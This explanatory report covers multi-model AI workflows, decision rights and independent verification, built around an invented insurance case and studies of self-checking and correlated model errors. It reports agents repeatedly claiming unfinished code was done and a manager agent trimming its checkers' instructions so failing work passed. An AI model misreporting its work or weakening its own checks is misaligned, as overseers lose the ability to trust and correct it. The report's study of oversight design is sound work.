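# Independent Verification and Human Decision Rights in Multi-Model AI Workflows

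## What is a multi-model workflow, and what is a decision right?

In a multi-model workflow, several AI models share one long task. One model splits the task into parts, other models do the parts, and the results are combined into a single product, such as a research report, a piece of software or a recommendation about a patient. Most of the models are large language models, which are trained on a vast amount of writing and produce text and commands for other programs.

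Each model in such a workflow usually runs as an agent. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, defines agents more mechanically as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model calls a tool, such as a search engine, reads the result, chooses the next call, and repeats until it stops. The orchestrator is the model or program that divides the task, assigns the parts and assembles the result. A worker is a model that carries out one part.

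Anthropic's research feature, as it stood in June 2025, illustrates the pattern. When a user enters a question, the orchestrator plans the research and saves the plan to a separate memory, because the model loses access to text beyond a limit of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). It then starts workers in parallel, typically three to five, each on a different part of the question. Each worker searches, evaluates the results, searches again, and returns a summary of its findings. The orchestrator combines these summaries and either starts more workers or stops. A final agent adds a source for each claim in the finished report before it goes to the user.

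The condensing is deliberate because it lets the system cover far more material than one model could hold at once. On Anthropic's internal test, the arrangement beat a single model by 90.2%. But the orchestrator writes the final report without having read most of what the workers read, and the sequence has no step at which another model or a person can refuse the report. That may be fine for a user who asked the question and can read the answer sceptically, but it is less acceptable for someone affected by a decision based on it. Anthropic also found that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so they only make economic sense for valuable tasks, and those are often the tasks where a wrong answer has serious consequences.

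Two more parts of a workflow, verifiers and gates, deal with wrong answers. A verifier checks a result and returns a verdict. It can be another model, an ordinary program or a person. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a tool in which OpenAI's GPT drafts a report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. A gate stops the workflow until a specified check or approval succeeds. Without a gate, the workflow can release a result even if the verifier rejects it.

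Engineers do not always use the word "gate" so strictly. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which nine workers vote yes or no on a question. The gate either accepts the majority's answer or sends the case to a verifier, whose verdict replaces it. One rule in the main comparison sends only close votes to the verifier, which amounts to about 26% of cases, and accepts the rest on the vote alone. Krishnamaneni also reviewed the documentation of four popular software kits for building such workflows. All four offer ways to delegate work and hand over control, but the builder still has to supply the rule for accepting a verdict.

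In KPMG's September 2026 survey, 25% of organisations were developing or deploying multi-agent systems, up from 6% in the previous two quarters. That figure probably overstates actual use, since Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) reports that only a small minority of firms run agentic AI in meaningful production, and even fewer run multi-agent systems at scale.

### An invented example: a request for back surgery

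In this invented example, a health insurer uses a multi-model workflow to prepare recommendations on whether a requested treatment is medically necessary. The patient, the policy and all the figures are also invented.

A surgeon asks a 58-year-old patient's insurer to pay for a spinal fusion, an operation that permanently joins two or more vertebrae. The patient has back pain and a weakening left leg. The insurer's policy requires six months of physiotherapy first, unless the patient is losing strength in a limb. The request comes with 240 pages of medical records.

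1. The orchestrator reads the request and writes an assignment for each worker.
2. The record reader, a model, goes through the 240 pages and returns a one-page summary of the diagnosis and the treatments so far.
3. The guideline searcher, another model, looks up the criteria for the operation in clinical guidelines and in the insurer's policy.
4. The drafter, a third model, receives the summary and the criteria and writes a recommendation to approve, to deny or to ask for more information, with reasons.
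5. The orchestrator assembles a case file, and the verifier checks it and returns a pass or a fail.
6. At the first gate, a fail sends the file back to the orchestrator and a pass sends it on to a licensed physician who works for the insurer.
7. At the second gate, nothing leaves the building until the physician signs. An ordinary program then sends the decision to the surgeon and the patient.

Every one of these can go wrong, mostly without any visible sign.

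The orchestrator might send the guideline searcher the query "criteria for spinal fusion" without mentioning the weak leg. The searcher then returns the six-month rule without the exception that applies to this patient. Anthropic's own system had similar trouble. When the orchestrator gave short instructions like "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker researched the car-industry chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Even with a good assignment, the searcher can fail by retrieving last year's edition of the guideline.

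Suppose the record reader skips the physiotherapy notes, which are on pages 201 to 214 in a sideways scan from a different clinic. Its summary contains the line "no physiotherapy documented". The drafter turns this into the much stronger statement "the patient has not tried physiotherapy" and recommends denial.

The verifier then receives the draft, the summary and the criteria, but not the 240 pages. It passes the draft because the draft agrees with the summary, a verdict that is correct only in the narrow sense that the draft follows from the material the verifier was given. The first gate can also fail. If the builder set it to treat a verifier timeout as a pass, drafts go through unchecked whenever the verifier times out, as it might on a busy afternoon. The physician, who has 40 other cases that day, sees a well-written recommendation with a pass mark and signs it.

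The patient gets a letter of refusal because of 14 sideways pages, though no component failed dramatically. Anthropic warns that errors compound in systems like this because one failed step can send later steps down a different path. Krishnamaneni's voting model also allows for workers inheriting the same flawed source, in which case a wide margin of agreement can reflect a single mistake. In the example, the physician sees that the drafter and verifier agree, but both relied on one model's reading of the record.

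### Who may propose, approve, carry out and review

Who holds which power is a separate question from who does which piece of work, and it has a much older literature. A decision right is the recognised power to propose, approve, carry out, stop or reverse an action. A physician who could in principle object, but whose objection would change nothing, has no recognised power to stop an action.

The standard way of splitting a decision into parts comes from two financial economists, Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They wanted to explain a puzzle about large companies, charities and mutual funds. In all of these, the people who make the important decisions lose little of their own money when the decisions turn out badly. One might expect such organisations to do poorly against firms whose owners run them, and yet they survive and thrive. Fama and Jensen's explanation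 starts by dividing the decision process into four steps:

| Step | What it means in Fama and Jensen | Who does it at the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Generating proposals | The orchestrator and its workers prepare a recommendation |
| Ratification | Choosing which proposals go ahead | The physician signs or refuses |
| Implementation | Carrying out the ratified decision | The letter program notifies the patient; the payment system pays or does not |
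| Monitoring | Measuring how the deciders perform, and rewarding them accordingly | An audit team rereads a sample of closed cases and can replace a model that does badly |

They group initiation and implementation as "decision management", because the same people usually do both. They group ratification and monitoring as "decision control". They hypothesise that organisations of this kind survive by giving management and control to different people. Without effective control, decision-makers who do not bear the consequences are more likely to act against the interests of those who do. A footnote gives an example from auditing practice, where the employee who sends out the bills should have no role in receiving or recording customers' payments.

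The separation can be partial. One person can manage some decisions and control others, as long as nobody has exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision. Separation also takes resources, as Fama and Jensen acknowledge, and at the insurer it mainly takes physicians' time.

Fama and Jensen also describe an exception to separation. In a small firm where one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge, it is efficient to let them both manage and control, provided that they also own the firm and so bear the losses from their own mistakes. The orchestrator meets neither condition, so the exception does not justify letting it approve its own recommendations, even though it sits at the centre and has the best overview. The knowledge in the workflow is scattered among the workers, and the orchestrator has only their summaries. It also bears none of the losses from a wrong denial,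 which is enough by itself to rule out the exception. Fama and Jensen expect separation even in small, simple nonprofits, where combining the roles would otherwise be more efficient, because the decision-makers there do not bear the losses.

The theory only partly applies to AI models. Fama and Jensen wrote about people with interests of their own, and many of the mechanisms they describe depend on pay, reputation and the fear of dismissal. Those incentives do not work on an orchestrator. Separation is still useful because it only requires that the proposer can make mistakes that harm someone else. A model that skips 14 pages meets that condition without any motive. People have to replace the monitoring that works through rewards with something else, such as retraining the model or taking it out of service.

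### Checking, deciding and answering

The verifier has no row of its own in the table. Its verdict is evidence for whoever ratifies, and it becomes ratification only if the builder lets a pass release the result. This is common in software. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey from August 2026. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 56% already let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated evaluation alone or were working to permit this within a year, down from 75% in July.

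Checking and deciding are different jobs, though merging them is convenient. Checking means finding out whether a result is right, such as whether the record really lacks physiotherapy notes and whether the guideline really requires six months. Deciding means choosing what to do about the result, and even a verifier that never made mistakes would leave that choice open. Suppose the draft is accurate and the patient has not done the physiotherapy. The physician could still approve the surgery as an exception, or phone the surgeon. If a check instead finds that pages are missing from the file, the physician has to choose between waiting for them and approving the surgery now because the leg is getting worse.

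Answering for the outcome is a separate responsibility. Whoever holds it has to explain the decision to the patient, correct it if it was wrong, and take the consequences. A model can produce an explanation, but it can't lose a licence or pay compensation. In the insurer's case, the company answers for the outcome, and perhaps the physician does too. Companies often leave this responsibility vague. When KPMG (2026) surveyed 204 leaders of large US organisations in the spring, responsibility for AI-informed decisions was typically shared among senior executives. This may mean careful joint oversight, or that each executive assumes someone else is responsible.

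Problems arise when different parties are given these jobs without the means to do them. A physician who is accountable for a denial but never sees the 240 pages takes the blame for a check that somebody else designed. A law that requires a person to take part in such decisions does not by itself ensure that the person has the pages or the time to read them.

### What makes an output high-stakes

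A restaurant recommendation does not justify this effort. An output is high-stakes if an error in it would cause severe harm, and the stakes are higher still if the harm cannot be undone or falls on people who did not choose the system. Severity, reversibility and choice are all matters of degree.

Severity is straightforward, but irreversibility needs more care because reversing a decision does not always reverse its effects. If the patient wins an appeal after five months, the insurer can pay for the operation, but the strength in the leg may not come back. A wrong approval can also have irreversible effects, since a surgeon cannot simply undo a fusion the patient did not need.

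The last condition is where the patient differs from the risk-bearers in Fama and Jensen. A shareholder accepted the risk and can sell the shares, and a mutual fund customer can withdraw the money on demand. The patient's employer chose the insurer, the insurer chose the workflow, and the patient may not know the workflow exists. People in that position cannot protect themselves by leaving or double-checking, so any protection has to come from inside the workflow.

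Stakes should be assessed for each output rather than for a model or a whole system. The same drafter that recommends denying a fusion also writes requests for missing pages. A needless request causes a delay of a few days at most, though even that can matter for a patient with a weakening leg. An organisation therefore has to sort its outputs by their stakes before it can decide which of them need a verifier, a gate or a physician. Some have started to do this. In KPMG's September survey, 49% of organisations had defined high-risk scenarios in which they prohibit AI from deciding on its own.

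## Why should the orchestrator not approve its own result?

The cheapest verifier for the insurer's workflow would be the orchestrator itself. It already holds the case file, a review costs one more call to the same model, and no other component has as wide a view of the job. The problem is that nearly everything it would check the recommendation against comes out of its own earlier choices. In the invented spinal fusion case, that could go as follows:

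1. The orchestrator picks a plan. It treats the request as a question about the six-month physiotherapy rule.
2. It frames the subtasks to fit. It asks the record reader for past treatments and the guideline searcher for the physiotherapy criteria. Neither assignment mentions the weakening leg.
3. It receives summaries. The record reader's single page covers treatments, because the assignment was about treatments.
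4. It assembles the file and writes the covering text, which recommends denial because the record shows no six months of physiotherapy.
5. It reviews the file. The recommendation matches the summary, the summary matches the assignment, and the assignment matches the plan, so the file passes.

Each of those comparisons is accurate, but the patient still gets a wrong denial. The mistaken premise went in at step 1, and by step 5 nothing in the file contradicts it. A smarter model working from the same page would not help much. To find the mistake, it would have to check the 240 pages for something the plan left out, and a model that could identify the omission would probably have included it in the plan at the start.

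Verification is independent when its errors, information and authority do not come from whoever produced the result. Self-review fails the information condition for the reason just given. It can also fail the error condition, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, and the authority condition, because an orchestrator that arranges the checking can also weaken it. Of these problems, researchers have measured repeated mistakes most thoroughly.

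### How well do models check their own answers?

Self-checking rests on the hope that checking is easier than solving. For example, solving an equation can take a page of work, but testing a proposed solution only takes substitution. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested this idea on GPT-4, a model from 2023, using four sets of 100 puzzles: making 24 out of four numbers, colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, planning how to stack blocks, and the same block puzzles in disguised wording. GPT-4 proposed an answer, a separate query asked GPT-4 whether that answer was right, and any criticism went into the next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. In a comparison run, an ordinary program checked the answers against each puzzle's exact rules and replied only "right" or "wrong".

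| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | A program checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% |
| Block stacking | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| Block stacking, disguised | 4% | 0% | 10% |

Self-checking made GPT-4 worse on three of the four sets, often because it was too strict and the loop discarded correct answers. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings. The content of the criticism hardly mattered. Most of the gain came from the program's reliable verdicts, since the researchers kept most of it when they simply repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer.

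Models newer than GPT-4 solve far harder problems, but they still judge their own solutions less well than they produce them. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose whole-number answers can be graded exactly. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem and then chose one using its own judgement. At least one of the eight was right on 47 problems (54.7%), and the model chose a right one on 36 (41.9%). On the other 11, it submitted a wrong answer even though it had already produced the correct one.

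Choosing among the eight attempts still improved results. GPT-5.4-mini achieved 36% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have, and Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43%. Jain also argues that the gap widens as models get more capable, because the stronger of the two had the larger gap, but two models are not enough to establish a trend. A stronger verifier from another model family closed part of the gap, while a weaker one made the choices worse.

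The results are worse for small models. *SIEVE* (Kim, 2026) tested six small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on school-level word problems and short programming tasks. Each model worked under four conditions: no check, a plain request to check its own answer, a check with separate solver and verifier roles, and a check by a much more capable outside model. On the word problems, the plain self-check helped none of the six. One 4-billion-parameter model scored 15.5 percentage points lower, while the change for the larger models was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some Gemma models appeared to improve on the programming tasks, but those gains were also within the noise. Using an outside verifier did not guarantee a good check either, since it accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from Gemma models.

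The evidence so far could reflect general leniency rather than authorship, since a lenient model would accept any model's mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations using six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh session that did not reveal who had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own mistakes than the others'. After adjusting for general leniency and for differences in how hard each model's mistakes are to spot, the odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high for a model's own mistakes. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of comparable mistakes by others would accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own.

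Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the question again often fails to expose an error. When Jin and colleagues did this with wrong answers, the second attempt repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79.0% of cases.

They also measured the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong results that a verifier passes. For models judging their own answers, it averaged 71.0%. As an invented example, suppose 90% of the insurer's recommendations are right before any check, and the reviewer passes all of those along with 71% of the wrong ones. A pass then raises the chance that a recommendation is right from 90% to only 92.7%. With a false acceptance rate of 10%, it would rise to 98.9%. A frontier model reading text would probably do better than these small image models, but the insurer can't assume the lower rate without measuring it.

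Where an error appears also affects whether a model corrects it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. Across 14 models without special reasoning training, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. For example, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only about 28% of its "own". Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference.

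The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had actually made when those errors were presented as the user's. A fresh session is still worth having, but it leaves most real errors in place, perhaps because the model never had the knowledge to avoid them.

Stronger models vary considerably in how well they judge their own work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult open-ended mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at spotting errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions, and GPT-5 was more reliable than Gemini at criticising its own work. But GPT-5 also found Gemini's errors the hardest to spot, so some apparent favouritism arises because good models make subtle mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the great majority of solutions correct, regardless of which model wrote them.

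### What happens when the checker also runs the team?

Unlike a model answering a self-contained exam question, an orchestrator has to work from other models' reports. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as managers of the same fixed team of workers. Each manager could read only text and only some of the files, so it had to delegate anything involving images, audio or video. The test had 41 synthetic scenarios with 258 rounds of questions, and in some rounds new files replaced old ones. Programs graded the finished work. The best manager, Claude Fable 5, passed 74.4% of the rounds, and the weakest passed 34.5%. Almost no run completed a whole scenario without a mistake.

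Some of the recurring failures resemble the insurance case. Managers relied on a plausible but wrong transcript even though the original recording or image was available and a worker could have examined it. In a smart-home scenario, the wrong humidity reading came directly from such a transcript. Managers also kept relying on old beliefs after an update. In a product-launch scenario, the manager acknowledged a correction in conversation but never added it to the document. A self-review based on the conversation would conclude that the correction had been handled, and a reviewer would have to open the document to see that it was missing.

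Xiong and colleagues built these traps on purpose and gave the managers fairly small models as workers. They illustrated the failures with case studies but did not count how often each occurs, and they did not test self-approval itself.

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this question, because its system has to decide when a job is finished. The system translates programs from C into Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors, in runs of 28 to 90 hours. After each attempt, a worker reports one of five statuses: done, more work needed, blocked, infeasible, or error. The researchers classify these reports by comparing them with the actual state of the code. A false completion is a "done" report on unfinished work, for instance when tests fail or are missing. A repeated false completion is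 the same claim made after a validator has already listed what is wrong. In one run, a worker kept reporting completion while unsafe code remained, until the manager sent the case to a person.

For this reason, the worker can never end a job just by reporting that it is done. A validator and a code reviewer, both separate agents, must approve the work first. A manager agent directs them, and an ordinary program enforces the order of the steps.

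The manager can fail at oversight even though it writes no code and can't change any. In one experiment, the researchers removed the breakdown into small milestones and gave the system their largest program in one piece. The manager started sending the checkers altered instructions that left out the parts still failing. The controlling program enforced only the order of the steps, so it let the work through with 50 of the 83 provided tests passing. A repeat run under a fresh manager, meant as a double check, failed in the same way.

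This was one program in a deliberately weakened setup, so it can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. It does show that a gate can work exactly as designed and still let bad work through if the orchestrator writes the checker's instructions.

### What is the orchestrator's check good for?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in the orchestrator's favour. The study tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on equal computing budgets. In "independent" teams, the system joins the workers' outputs without comparing them. In "centralised" teams, an orchestrator cross-checks the workers' reasoning before combining it. Error amplification was 17.2 times the single-agent level in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones.

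Those numbers estimate, from the logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many answers were wrong. The latest version of the paper separates this from a second measure, a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates were 46.6% for a single agent, 46.3% for centralised teams and 37.0% for independent teams. So the orchestrator roughly made up for the damage done by splitting the task, but the team did no better than a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of coordination, the amplification measure had no significant effect on performance by itself.

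Still, cross-checking does catch errors. Context omissions, where an agent leaves out a needed fact that had already come up, occurred at 8.3% in centralised teams and 24.1% in independent ones. That makes cross-checking valuable when a file omits a weak leg mentioned earlier. But an orchestrator that cross-checks workers is mostly reading other agents' work. The experiment compared orchestrators with other team structures, including ones with no cross-checking, but it did not compare them with an outside verifier or isolate mistakes in the orchestrator's own plan.

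Models trained to reason at length also check their work while solving a problem. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) lists such checks, including putting a result back into the equation and testing it against the problem's conditions. This behavior appears to come from the training data. Tsui counted correction words such as "wait" and "hold on" in training datasets. Ordinary datasets typically had none per example, while two large datasets written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model only to judge its own solutions made it about as good at solving problems as training it to solve them.

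Self-checking can find the right answer even when most of a model's attempts agree on a wrong one. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to one AIME problem. Of these, 124 gave the same wrong answer and only one was right. When the model checked its own solutions, it gave the correct one a score of 0.98 and selected it. This is an illustration from a single problem.

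The evidence against self-checking may well weaken as models improve. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these become outdated. For instance, Anthropic's engineers had built a workaround for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up tasks early as it approached its context limit. For now, they still divide the roles in some long-running work, with one agent generating results and another evaluating them. InfoQ (2026) quotes Anthropic engineering lead Prithvi Rajasekaran calling this separation "a strong lever" against agents that overrate their own results.

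A better model would eventually solve the problem of high false acceptance rates, but two other objections to self-approval would remain. At step 5, the model would still have only the file that steps 1 to 4 produced. It would also still bear none of the loss from a wrong denial, which was the original reason for separating proposal from approval.

The orchestrator's check is still worth keeping. If the orchestrator rejects its own file, the result is another round of work. If it wrongly approves the file and nobody else has to approve it, the letter goes out. A builder can therefore let the orchestrator stop and redo the work but not release it. Redoing the work also needs a limit, given how many good answers GPT-4 discarded. In Wang and colleagues' system, the manager typically escalates after five to ten rounds without progress.

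### Where is self-approval acceptable?

Most decisions inside a workflow are too small to need a second party. The orchestrator can start another search, retry a failed call or send back a badly formatted summary on its own. In the translation system, software saves a copy after every step, so fixing a bad change usually takes only as long as restoring an earlier version. Agents there escalated 125 problems over the six main translations, and another agent standing in for the user settled 96 of them. These were problems such as wrong output formats, temporary connection errors and limits on the number of rounds.

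Being able to undo a mistake only helps if somebody notices it. All six translations passed every test available to the system, but they passed only between 62% and 92% of the tests that the researchers had kept hidden. The saved copies didn't help with those errors because nothing in the workflow had revealed them. Self-approval is reasonable when a mistake is both easy to reverse and likely to be noticed before it does harm.

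At the invented insurer, a needless request for missing pages usually meets both conditions, because the surgeon's office will soon reply that it already sent them. A wrong denial meets neither, since it may surface only on appeal, months later. A wrong approval may never surface, because patients do not usually appeal approvals.

The orchestrator's plan is a borderline case for physician approval. Changing the plan takes almost no effort while the patient's case is open, so a physician doesn't need to sign off on every plan. But by the time the file reaches the first gate, the plan has determined what the workers looked for and what they left out. Whoever checks the file there needs the surgeon's original request, the records themselves, and the authority to ask questions the plan left out.

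## When does one model's check of another count as independent?

Suppose the insurer stops the orchestrator from approving its own file and gives the check to a model from a different company. The new verifier may be less prone to the drafter's mistakes, but it still reads another model's one-page summary, depends on the same scan of the records, and gets its instructions from the orchestrator. Its approval could be good evidence that the file is correct, or almost no evidence.

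Engineers who build spacecraft and nuclear plants faced the same problem with human checkers, and their definitions of independence are a good place to start.

### What engineers require of an independent check

For high-risk software, engineers often bring in a separate team for "independent verification and validation". Verification checks that the software meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it does what its users need. A text from the National Academies Press describes independence as the "most misunderstood" feature of this work. The engineering body IEEE (2005) defines three parts of independence in an annex to the 2004 edition of its standard 1012.

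Technical independence means the checkers did not help develop the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools. If they have to share a tool with the developers, they test it first, because errors in the tool could hide errors in the software.

Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the check and chooses what to examine, how and when. It sends its findings to the developers and the programme managers at the same time, without asking the developers for permission.

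Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget. Otherwise, developers whose project is running late can take money from the checkers, who might delay it further.

These definitions come from an old edition, and IEEE (2025) has since published a new one. But NASA's *SWE-141*, a page in the agency's software handbook, uses the same three parts. NASA requires independent verification for human spaceflight and for projects that cost more than $1 billion, among others. The checkers can't belong to a company associated with the developer. For safety systems in American nuclear plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* (2013) endorsed the 2004 edition with some exceptions. The annex only defines independence, so it is up to regulators and customers to require it.

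IEEE also describes weaker arrangements. In one, called "modified", the main contractor manages both the development and the checking, and the checkers report to that contractor. IEEE considers managerial independence compromised here. It treats this arrangement as suitable for important systems, but regulations generally require a fully separate organisation where a failure could kill people or cause major financial or social loss. An orchestrator that picks the verifier, writes its assignment and receives its verdict is in the same position as that contractor. This can go wrong, as it did when the manager agent in Wang and colleagues' code-translation system trimmed its checkers' instructions.

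For AI models, it helps to divide independence a little differently:

| Kind of independence | What it requires | How the insurer's verifier could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The verifier does not tend to make the same mistakes as the drafter | Both models misread the same exception in the policy |
| Information | The verifier sees the original material | It gets the one-page summary without the 240 pages |
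| Evidence | The verifier can establish facts with its own tools and sources | It gets all 240 pages, but as text from a scanning program that garbled the sideways ones |
| Authority | The producer cannot choose, limit or overrule the check | The orchestrator writes the verifier's instructions and decides how many tokens it may use |

Technical independence covers the first three rows. Managerial and financial independence both fall under authority, because running out of tokens partway through a document stops a model's check just as running out of money stops a team's.

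A different vendor only helps with the first row, and even there it may help less than one would expect.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

One old proposal for safer software was to have several teams write the same program separately, run every version at once, and use the majority's output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are unrelated, two given versions fail together on only one input in a million.

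Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on one million more. A separate, heavily tested program supplied the right answers.

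Of the students' 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If failures had been unrelated, Knight and Leveson's formula predicts that two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, roughly ten times as many. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved versions from both universities, so having the same teachers cannot alone explain them. Some mistakes were easy to make. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. This oversight made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

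Knight and Leveson tested one fairly small problem, and most of their programmers had little professional experience. They concluded only that running several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They suggested, as one explanation, that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make similar mistakes. That could easily apply to AI models too, and models also learn from much of the same text.

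### How much does a shared error cost?

The value of a check depends on three numbers. Let a be the solver's accuracy, meaning the share of results that are right before the check. Let T be the share of right results that the verifier accepts, and F its false acceptance rate. The accuracy of the accepted results is then:

accepted accuracy = aT / (aT + (1 − a)F)

The fraction divides the correct results that pass by all results that pass. The verifier gain is the accepted accuracy minus a.

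As an invented example, take 1,000 of the insurer's recommendations, of which 900 are right (a = 0.90), and a verifier that accepts 95% of the right ones (T = 0.95). Only the false acceptance rate differs between the columns:

| | Few shared errors (F = 0.20) | Many shared errors (F = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Right results accepted | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong results accepted | 20 | 60 |
| Accepted accuracy | 97.7% | 93.4% |
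| Verifier gain | 7.7 points | 3.4 points |

Three times as many wrong recommendations get through when the verifier shares many of the drafter's errors as when it shares few. The verifier's accuracy, which counts both correct passes and correct fails, drops only from 93.5% with few shared errors to 89.5% with many. A verifier that passed everything would be 90% accurate, but its gain would be zero.

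The value of a second verifier depends on whether it misses the same wrong results as the first. By the same arithmetic, if two verifiers each accept 20% of wrong results and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of wrong results get past both, and accepted accuracy rises to 99.5%. If both miss the same 20%, the second verifier catches nothing new but rejects some more right results, so accepted accuracy is about 97.6%, slightly worse than with one verifier.

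### Is a model from another family different enough?

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) computed verifier gain for pairings of 37 models on nine benchmarks, which ranged from Sudoku and school mathematics to general knowledge. Models checked their own answers, those of a different-sized model from the same family, or those of a model from another family. The gain was smallest for self-checks, slightly larger within a family and largest across families.

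Lu and colleagues found that verifiers that were better at solving the problems themselves were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. They also scored how similar two models' written solutions were, and found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more like their own, even when the models came from different families.

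Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as separate families here even though the same company made both, so the result isn't really about changing vendors. The models were also open-weight and had at most 72 billion parameters, which puts them well behind the current frontier.

Gains were also larger in logic and mathematics than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as producing it. The insurer's problem is partly factual. If neither the drafter nor the verifier has learned that the physiotherapy rule has an exception for a weakening limb, using models from two companies doesn't help, so the verifier has to be able to look the rule up.

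Evidence from a much larger set of models gives less support for changing vendors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of over 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models that shared a provider or an architecture made more similar errors, consistent with Lu and colleagues' findings. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

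These findings are compatible. A stronger verifier makes fewer mistakes overall, so it can be a better check on another family's model, but the mistakes it still makes are increasingly ones that other strong models also make.

In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges also give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Jin and colleagues had measured a model's leniency towards its own errors, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues found similar leniency towards other models that resemble the judge.

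An organisation can measure how similar two models are instead of relying on their brand names. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, did this using ordinary text. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file compressor. If two models put their answers together in similar ways, the answers shrink more when compressed together than when compressed separately. Tieman and Markou corrected for length and the mix of characters, then used the result to measure how different the models were.

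Pairs that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks, though the association was modest. The researchers then picked groups of five models for their diversity and had each group vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. This reduction of about one in ten is worthwhile if it only requires choosing models better, but most of the errors remain. Tieman and Markou suspect that similar training data and methods have made models more alike, leaving little diversity to choose from.

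### What can a larger group of models not fix?

When one other model is not different enough, a workflow can ask several, but Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, sets out a hard limit on how accurate the result can be. The limit applies to any system that asks several models and outputs one of their answers, whether by taking a vote or by using a router, a program that picks a model for each question. If every model is wrong, the system is wrong no matter which answer it picks. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed one minus the co-failure rate, the share of cases on which every model in the group is wrong.

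People who build such systems usually look at a different number, the average correlation between the errors of two models. The co-failure rate can't be worked out from it. In this invented example, two groups of three models each answer four yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Who is wrong in group 1 | Who is wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ana and Ben | Dov, Eve and Fay |
| B | Ana and Cal | Dov |
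| C | Ben and Cal | Eve |
| D | Nobody | Fay |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so any statistic based on pairs is the same for both. But group 1 always has at least one model with the right answer, so its ceiling is 100%. In group 2, every model is wrong on question A, so its ceiling is 75%.

A group can also score below its ceiling. A majority vote in group 1 gets only question D right, because two wrong models outvote the right one on every other question. In group 2, the vote reaches its ceiling of 75%.

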